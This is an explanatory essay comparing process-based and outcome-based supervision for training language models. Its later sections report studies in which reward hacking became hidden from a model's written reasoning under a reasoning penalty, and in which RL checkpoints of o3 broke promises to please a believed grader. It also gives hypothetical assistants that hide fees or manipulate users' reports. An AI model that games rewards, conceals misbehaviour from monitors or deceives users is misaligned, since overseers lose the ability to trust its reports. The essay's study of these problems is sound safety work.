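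Anthropic's list of principles has since grown into *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. In *Scaling Laws*, an interview published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) say that the document is 20,000 words long and that Anthropic uses it in both supervised learning and RL. The use of a constitution is therefore not enough to show where a company's training method falls between process-based and outcome-based supervision.

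### Deliberative alignment trains on the reasoning

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models, which write out reasoning before they respond, to follow its safety rules:

1. Developers give a model a prompt and the relevant part of the safety specification. The model writes reasoning that refers to the rules, then a response.
2. A reward model with access to the rules scores these examples, and the developers discard the poor ones.
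3. The developers remove the specification from the prompts and use SFT to train a model on both the reasoning and the response. The model has to learn the rules, because it no longer sees them.
4. RL continues the training, with rewards from the same reward model.

If the tenant's request were in the dataset, the reasoning might contain a statement that the request is blackmail, a rule against helping with crimes, and a decision to offer a lawful letter instead. The model would be trained on every token of this reasoning, whereas Constitutional AI would discard the equivalent critique.

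During RL, however, the judge is given only the prompt and the final response, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Penalizing bad thoughts could teach a model to leave them out of its written reasoning while still acting on them.

| Stage | What the model learns to write | What the evaluator saw | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI: self-critique | The revised response | The earlier response | Process-based for the response |
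| Constitutional AI: AI feedback | Responses that score highly | Two complete responses | Same as RLHF |
| Deliberative alignment: SFT | Reasoning and response | Reasoning and response | Process-based for both |
| Deliberative alignment: RL | Reasoning and responses that score highly | The response | Process-based for the response, outcome-based for each line of reasoning |

OpenAI calls the method "a combination of process- and outcome-based supervision". That is accurate if each line of reasoning counts as a step. If the whole response counts as one step, both stages are process-based, because the judge's evaluation never depends on what a response leads to.

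OpenAI also contrasts the method with Constitutional AI, which it says trains only on labels generated from the specification. This describes the AI feedback phase well but leaves out the self-critique phase, which trains on complete revisions. Neither phase, however, trains the model on reasoning about the principles.

The results also depend on the form of the rules. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) reports that open models that referred to long safety codes became less helpful and were not consistently less harmful. Training with simple codes and illustrative cases gave more robust results.

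### What "Teaching Claude Why" found

Anthropic has tested how much including reasons in demonstrations helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They fine-tuned copies of the model on different datasets and measured each copy's average rate of misbehavior across the three tests.

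| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, scaled up | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | – | 19% |

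A language model filtered the dataset that reduced misbehaviour to 15%, keeping only transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation. If the assistant's choice counts as the step, this is a foresight judgement of its conduct. But the filter didn't assess the reasons for the choice, so if each line of reasoning counts as a step, it is like selecting mathematics solutions only by their final answers.

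The dataset that reached 3% went through the same check, but the researchers had told the model in advance to be open, to work within established rules and to leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, as OpenAI deletes its specification. The model's responses were more likely to discuss its ethics and values, and SFT then trained on that discussion token by token. The researchers conclude that admirable reasoning in the examples works better than good behaviour alone. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasoning, though, because the instructions could also have changed the assistant's behaviour in other ways.

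In the advice dataset, the user faces a dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. This resembles the self-critique phase of Constitutional AI but uses a much fuller statement of principles. Leaving out the rewrite raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. In a separate automated audit, training on the advice data also led to less misbehaviour than training on dilemmas like those in the test.

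"Reasoning" in these experiments means the explanation the assistant gives the user. The datasets contained no hidden reasoning, because the researchers had turned off the model's extended thinking. Their results therefore support training on stated reasons, but they don't show what happens when developers train on hidden reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The distinction between process and outcome hardly applies to this training, because the texts don't demonstrate how to respond to a user. The documents describe good conduct, and the stories give a character's reasons for it.

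### When a rubric is process-based

A judge can also score a response against a rubric written for that particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, using a reference answer as a guide. One version of their reward is

r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

where c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is that criterion's weight. Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take ibuprofen for back pain. The rubric says that the reply should ask about other medicines (1.0), give the maximum dose (0.7), suggest gentle exercise (0.3), and avoid diagnosing a cause without an examination (0.9). A reply that meets every criterion except the dose scores 2.2/2.9, or about 0.76. A blank reply would score 0.31, because it avoids the diagnosis.

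Gunjal and colleagues note that RLVR is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion that checks the answer. A rubric therefore makes a method process-based only when its items describe conduct rather than results.

| Possible item | What it describes | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about other medicines before recommending a drug | Conduct | Process-based |
| Bases each claim on the studies it found | Conduct | Process-based, if the judge can see the studies |
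| Reaches the same conclusion as the reference answer | The final answer | Outcome-based for the lines before it |
| The patient's pain is gone within a week | A consequence | Outcome-based |

A rubric can combine several of these kinds of item, so its reward can be a mixture. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalize spurious reasoning steps, which a simple answer check would accept.

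Rubrics can improve training without giving feedback on separate steps. In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on a judge's overall ratings scored 23.9% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A model trained on ratings from a judge that also had a rubric scored 35.9%. With the rubric, the judge considered all the criteria but still gave each response one overall rating.

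This single rating doesn't show which steps are good and which are bad. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a judge examine each step in 1,000 mathematics solutions. Half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one wrong step, and 18.2% of the steps in those solutions were wrong. In solutions with incorrect answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct.

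Their alternative links each rubric item to the step it describes. The software adds up the step's points, compares the total with the same-numbered step in other solutions to the problem, and applies the result only to that step's tokens. It then adds the usual GRPO advantage for a correct or incorrect final answer. On the 2025 AIME competition, 46.7% of attempts had a correct answer and no wrong steps, up from 34.5% with one rubric score per response.

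The method mixes process-based and outcome-based supervision, and the outcome score can still outweigh the process score. In the earlier example with two correct solutions out of eight, every line of the face-mask solution had an advantage of +1.73. If the nonsensical line scores −1 on the rubric, its total is +0.73, so training still reinforces it, though less than the lines around it.

Comparing steps by position can also be misleading, because the second step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the second step of another. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models to reason from medical evidence, instead compares steps that have similar context and retrieved evidence. It can then give a search credit for being better than another search the model might have made at that point.

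Some criteria for judging conduct are derived from outcomes. Xie and colleagues had GPT-5 solve each problem several times, then write criteria based on the differences between its correct and incorrect solutions. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards reasoning that meets criteria the model itself proposes, but keeps only those that correlate with correct answers. A strict reader could call both methods outcome-based, as with distillation from an outcome-trained teacher. But the criteria offer a safeguard that a success rate doesn't, provided someone reads them, because a developer can judge whether a criterion such as "checks the units before adding" describes good reasoning.

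Rewarding conduct also encourages models to display it just to earn the reward. If a rubric gives points for checking one's work, a model can earn them by checking repeatedly. With one rubric score per response, 48.1% of the attempts on AIME 2025 got stuck rewriting and rechecking earlier steps, and many never finished. Xie and colleagues' method reduced this to 26.5%. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the combined rubric score a "proxy objective", a stand-in for what the developers want.

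### Does the judge's own reasoning matter?

An AI judge often writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In one version of Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues prompted the feedback model to think step by step. This made larger models noticeably better at choosing the preferable response, but the reward model was trained only on the choice, not the reasoning. The reasoning also made the judge too confident, with probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% probability corresponds to a gap of 0.41 between the two responses' scores, compared with 3.9 for 98%.

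The judge's reasoning doesn't change where the trained model's supervision falls between process-based and outcome-based, because the model still gets a score for its response. The reasoning can affect whether that score is a good one. Developers also train judges, and that training can be outcome-based, rewarding the right verdict, or process-based, rewarding sound criticism.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) compared AI judges' critiques with human ones. When a judge chose the response that people preferred, its critique was still flawed in 26.10% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% for RM-R1, a judge with 7 billion parameters. Some critiques were false, while others made minor complaints and missed the main fault. This mismatch between choice and critique was very rare in mathematics, where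 a model is unlikely to reach the right answer by bad reasoning.

A judge chooses between two responses, so a guess is right half the time. Suppose it can tell which response is better in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of all pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Gemini's results were close to this, with 82% accuracy and about 26% flawed critiques, though a flawed critique doesn't prove that the judge guessed. Critiques were also counted as sound if they resembled a person's, so one that made a good point the person had missed could be counted as flawed.

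The researchers then trained judges with a reward of 1 for the right verdict, plus a bonus if the critique matched the main points of a human one. A wrong verdict received no reward, however good the critique. Where they had no human critiques, another model predicted the bonus. They trained one chatbot with the resulting judge and another with a judge that had learnt from verdicts alone. The first chatbot won 52.33% of comparisons between the two and lost 39.41%. Better reasoning in the judge seems to produce a better chatbot, although AI judges also decided these comparisons.

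*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. Even the best judges gave only about 40% of the reasons that people gave. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, were about equally good at picking the preferred response, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the human reasons. Rewarding a judge for its reasons as well as its verdict, rather than for its verdict alone, raised the match with human reasons from 25% to 37%.

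One of their examples shows how a correct verdict can still be a poor guide for training. A user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The first response left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. The second used the name, kept to the limit, and had the heading "Under 100 Characters". Both judges correctly preferred the second response, but o3 checked the length and name, while o3-mini praised its heading and emoji. A chatbot trained on o3-mini's verdicts could learn to add the heading to advertisements of any length.

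## What a method's place predicts about the trained model

Where a training method falls between process-based and outcome-based supervision depends on what its feedback evaluates. Whether this also predicts anything about the trained model is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly in mathematics. In that work, models trained only on final answers reached correct answers through bad reasoning more often than models trained on human solutions. Much of that difference disappeared when a reward model with access to the reasoning was also used, even if it had been trained only on final answers. There is less evidence about the aims models develop, and it provides little reason to infer a model's aims from the kind of supervision it had.

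### The first controlled comparison

Uesato and colleagues ran their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using 7,118 for training and 1,319 for testing. Every model started from the same pretrained language model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answers incorrectly. Trace error is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong reasoning step. They left solutions with wrong answers out of the second measure because a program can easily find those, whereas someone has to read a solution to notice bad reasoning behind a right answer. For each of ten models, pairs of raters read 200 solutions with correct answers.

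For each test problem, a model wrote 96 solutions and software chose one. Without a reward model, the software picked at random among the solutions that reached the most common answer. Otherwise, it used scores from either an outcome reward model, trained to predict whether the final answer would be right, or a step reward model, trained on people's judgements of each line.

In the table, "final answers" means fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions. Each group is ordered from the most outcome-based method to the most process-based. The brackets show how much the trace error depends on the choice of rater.

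| Training | Solution chosen by | Trace error | Final-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reward model** | | | |
| Final answers | Majority vote | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 23.5% |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 20.2% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 22.3% |
| **Reward model only chooses** | | | |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 16.6% |
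| Human solutions, then final answers | Outcome reward model | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 14.2% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 14.8% |
| Human solutions | Step reward model | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 14.1% |
| **Reward model trains and chooses** | | | |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 13.8% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 12.7% |
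| Human solutions, then step reward model's scores | Step reward model | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 12.9% |

Without a reward model, the two extremes, training on final answers and imitating human solutions, produced almost the same number of correct answers. They differed in trace error, the share of correct answers with at least one wrong step in the reasoning, which was about 20% after training on final answers and about 11% after imitation. Training the imitation model further on final answers increased the number of correct answers. Its trace error also rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant.

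The order does not hold when a method uses a reward model. With one, all five models that had started from human solutions had trace errors between 3.4% and 4.4%, and the model with the lowest error was trained on the outcome reward model's scores. RL directly on final answers reached a trace error of 3.7% in a model that had trained on human solutions. The paper's summary gives 12.4% as the best trace error for this method, which is true only of models that had never trained on human solutions.

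Step labels also made little difference when a reward model was used to choose solutions. The final-answer error was 14.1% with step labels and 14.8% with the outcome reward model. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI later compared the two approaches on harder problems and found a clearer advantage for step labels.

The type of supervision also predicted how much a model gained from being allowed to decline problems. When models could skip the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, those trained on human solutions made about a fifth as many errors on the rest, while the one trained on final answers made about a third as many. On an unfamiliar set of pre-algebra problems, however, every model had a final-answer error between 60% and 70%, and the researchers saw no noticeable trend with the type of supervision.

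The ranges in the table reflect disagreement between raters and are not confidence intervals. The lower figure counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found an error, and the upper figure counts it if either did. Imitating human solutions produces a lower rate of flawed solutions than training on final answers by both measures (4.8% against 7.9%, and 18.0% against 31.7%). The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction, especially because the sample of 200 solutions adds roughly five percentage points of uncertainty to each rate.

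### A reward model that learnt to check the reasoning

The outcome reward model was trained on solutions in which every line had the same label, based on whether the final answer was correct. If a solution has three sound lines and a mistake in the fourth that spoils the answer, all four lines are labeled wrong, though a person would label only the fourth wrong. Even so, the model's predictions agreed with people's labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the outcome labels it was trained on.

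Part of this is expected. A reward model given only three correct lines can't detect a mistake that comes later, so "correct" is a sensible prediction even though the training label is "wrong". But Uesato and colleagues report similar results for the last line alone, when the model has the entire solution. This fits their suspicion that checking lines was easier for the model than computing the answer.

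The effect of how solutions are chosen supports this. For the model trained to imitate people, choosing solutions with the outcome reward model instead of a majority vote reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error covers only solutions with the right answer, so a reward model that checked only answers could hardly have reduced it this much.

The researchers then used the reward model to train a model that had seen only five worked examples, fine-tuning it on whichever of its 96 solutions the reward model scored highest. Trace error was 5.5%, compared with 12.4% when they kept solutions for having the right answer. The feedback was still outcome-based in origin, because all of the reward model's labels came from an answer key. But the reward model took the reasoning as input, whereas an answer check ignores it. In this experiment, the evaluator's input predicted trace error better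 than the source of its labels did.

The drop is less certain than the averages suggest, because it comes entirely from solutions that only one of the two raters faulted. If we count only solutions that both raters faulted, the rates are 2.1% before and 2.6% after, or about four and five solutions out of 200. The solutions that only one rater faulted may still contain real errors, since a careful rater can catch what another misses, but a larger sample with more raters could change the result.

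Uesato and colleagues' caution about applying this outside mathematics matters most where bad conduct can improve the result. If manipulation makes users report more satisfaction, a reward model trained on reported satisfaction may score manipulation highly. Developers could penalize such behaviour, but the researchers point out that this works only when someone can detect it. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome-based feedback when there is a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback otherwise.

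Scoring steps doesn't guarantee sound steps either, as Palandye and colleagues' experiment with a small model showed.

### Judges trained only on their verdicts

More recent work has deliberately produced the same kind of transfer. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained language models to judge other models' solutions. The judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then gives a verdict on the outcome. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels receive no reward of their own, but GRPO applies the same advantage to every token, including those in the reasoning and the labels.

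The researchers tested the judges on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model finds the first wrong step in a solution. One judge with 4 billion parameters rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 after training on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome. A published model trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but it was built on a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 with no such training.

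The written thinking was essential. When Fan and colleagues had a similar judge produce its labels without thinking first, training improved its step score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with thinking. They explain this with a lower limit on how much the thinking must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

All terms are in bits. U is the judge's uncertainty about the outcome before it reasons. E is the uncertainty corresponding to the judge's rate of wrong verdicts, and L is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even for someone who knew which steps were valid.

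Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the judge can't tell which before it thinks, so U is 1 bit. If 10% of its verdicts are wrong, E is about 0.47. In a subject where the validity of the steps fully determines whether the answer is correct, L is zero, and the thinking must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If someone who knew every step's validity would still be wrong about the outcome 10% of the time, L is also about 0.47, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.06 bits. The judge's accuracy then no longer proves that it examined the steps, though it may have done so.

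Results on agents fit this account. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, even if every step it took was valid. On a test of finding the first error in agents' work, training improved three judges by an average of 2.5, 5.4 and 4.5 points, but one of them got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

The transfer can fail even in mathematics. One weaker model quickly got better at verdicts, but its step score peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for guessing whether a solution was wrong. They recommend starting with a model that already reasons well step by step, and stopping training when verdicts stop improving and responses start getting shorter.

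Their judges also learnt to find errors in other models' reasoning, which is a different skill from reasoning soundly. The practical benefit was smaller than the gain in error-finding suggests. When choosing among eight solutions to a problem, the best judge picked a correct one 73.3% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the same model before training.

### How much more data outcome feedback needs

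Other research compares how many examples a learner needs with each kind of feedback. The 2025 paper *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* proves that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally much harder than learning from steps. The proof applies to offline RL, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed collection of past trajectories.

The aim is to recover each step's score from the totals. Suppose a café's receipts show only what people bought and the total they paid. If tea and a bun cost £5, tea and soup £7, and a bun and soup £6, then tea must cost £3, a bun £2 and soup £4. Similarly, an algorithm can look for step rewards whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then give them to any method that needs them.

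*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* limits the resulting error in a policy's estimated value. Leaving out a constant, the limit is

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(N/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, N is the number of reward functions considered, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Halving the error takes four times as many trajectories, and keeping the same limit when the task becomes twice as long takes eight times as many.

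C measures how well the old data covers what the new policy does. If the new policy takes some action in 20% of trajectories and the old data contains it in 2%, C is at least 10. Surprisingly, the theorem requires coverage only of single steps, not of whole trajectories. Suppose a task has ten steps with two choices at each, the old data came from random choices, and the new policy always makes the same choices. Each choice is only twice as common under the new policy as in the old data, but the full sequence is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as common.

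That advantage depends on different trajectories passing through the same situations. In written reasoning, researchers usually treat all the text so far as the situation at each step. Two solutions that differ in their first line then share no later situations, and covering the last step means covering the whole solution. This weakens the guarantees for both step feedback and outcome feedback, so the comparison between them still holds, but both guarantees are weak.

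The theorem also assumes that the outcome reward is the sum of the step rewards. This assumption fails if the step rewards are people's judgements of each line, because an answer check doesn't lower the face-mask solution's score for its nonsensical line. The theorem compares reporting the same reward step by step with reporting it as a total, but developers choosing between process-based and outcome-based supervision are often choosing between different rewards.

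Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate how much more data a learner needs when it sees only each trajectory's total reward. For a task with H steps, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with only totals, compared with H³/ε² when every step's reward is visible. For a task with 50 steps, that is roughly 50 times as many, ignoring constants. The gap appears even in a task with two actions per step and no randomness in what follows them, so it comes purely from combining many rewards into one number. Comparing pairs of trajectories, as in RLHF, gives nearly the same dependence on H.

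The result is different when the outcome isn't a sum. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step does, and prove that the number of trajectories required can double with each extra step. Imagine a lock with 20 switches that opens only when all of them are in the right position. It has 2²⁰ settings, or about a million, so a thousand random attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of opening it. If a light beside each switch showed whether it was right, one attempt would be enough to find the right setting.

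Long agent tasks can resemble this lock, because one bad action may make the whole task fail. The result is less worrying for RLVR on problems that a model already solves a quarter of the time, since the model generates its own attempts and many of them succeed. The theorems therefore help developers judge whether outcome feedback will be practical, but they don't predict whether a model will reach high rewards in the way its developers intended.

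### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Scoring a model's reasoning directly can go wrong, even though it is an obvious remedy if outcome-based supervision ignores that reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

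Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% increase applies to the hacks themselves, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned 89 of the first 100 in its reasoning, but only about 80 of the 126, so the number it left out rose from 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have seen slightly fewer hacks, even though the total rose by about a quarter.

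In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty reduced the mentions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, because the quoted passage doesn't give the change in hacking for the comparison run.

A penalty on a line of reasoning is process-based by DeepMind's definition and doesn't depend on what the line led to. It still made the reasoning a less useful record of what the model was doing. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and not writing about them was often easier. OpenAI tried to avoid this risk in deliberative alignment by hiding the reasoning from its judge during RL. Uesato and colleagues' annotators judged whether each line of a solution was correct, and a model can't pass that test by leaving out a necessary calculation.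 But when the test is whether a thought is honest or proper, the model can pass by not writing the thought down.

### Later checkpoints side with the grader

A model may also learn to seek the approval of its grader, the person or program that scores it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They consider a model reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about the grader changes its behaviour.

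Ordinary tests can't detect this. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that follows the developers and one that follows the grader do the same thing. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. They wrote a collection of documents from which a reader would conclude that OpenAI's leadership values honesty but the grader rewards finishing the task. A matching collection reversed the two preferences.
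2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had promised a supervisor something and had to break the promise to finish.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke it.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe it or might realize it was being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice.

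The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a long RL run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Share of promises broken | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 24% | 40% | 16 points |
| Late version | 9% | 87% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, but much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would have concluded that further RL had improved it.

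The researchers found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of the model more often followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers. When the documents described a conflict only between users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. RL seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

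None of this reveals the model's final goals. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. A contributor to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* objects to describing o3 at the end of this training as merely seeking reward on the current task, and thinks the correct interpretation is "we can't tell what it is".

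The experiment also compares stages of one training run rather than comparing process-based with outcome-based supervision, so it gives no reason to expect that judging each step would have prevented the trend. A person who approves each action is still a grader, and a model can learn to predict that person's approval as readily as it can a test result.

### What training rewards and what a model learns to want

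An RL update uses the text a model wrote and the score that text received, with no separate information about why the model wrote it. If two motives lead to the same behaviour in training, that behaviour gets the same score under either motive.

Suppose the travel assistant's training is process-based, with a supervisor approving each step in advance and each approval affecting only that step. This training could produce an assistant that tries to find the best trip for the traveller, or one that tries to propose whatever the supervisor will approve. The two get identical scores as long as the supervisor approves only good proposals. But suppose the assistant finds a cheap fare with a large baggage fee, listed on a page that the supervisor never checks. The first assistant would mention the fee, while the second would leave it out because the fare looks better without it.

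Switching to outcome-based supervision would replace one ambiguity with another. If the score depends on whether the traveller reports a successful trip, the assistant may learn to pursue either a successful trip or a favourable report. These goals lead to different behaviour only when the assistant can influence the report, for instance by persuading the traveller that a six-hour delay was normal.

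The type of supervision predicts which behaviour can earn reward. MONA's test-writing experiment and the RLHS shopping study both found the expected differences in behaviour. In both cases, the researchers knew which flaw the feedback would miss and tested for it.

These predictions cover only the pressure from one stage of training. A model can arrive with habits that this stage never rewarded, as Khalifa and colleagues' student model did after imitating a few cheating solutions. It can also keep a wrong motive that happens to earn high scores. The usual remedy is to add training cases in which that motive leads to different behaviour from the right one. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores well on the new cases too. Penalizing the travel assistant for the hidden baggage fee might teach it to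 be open with travellers, or only that the supervisor now checks baggage fees. To find out which, developers need to test it on a different charge that it believes nobody will check.
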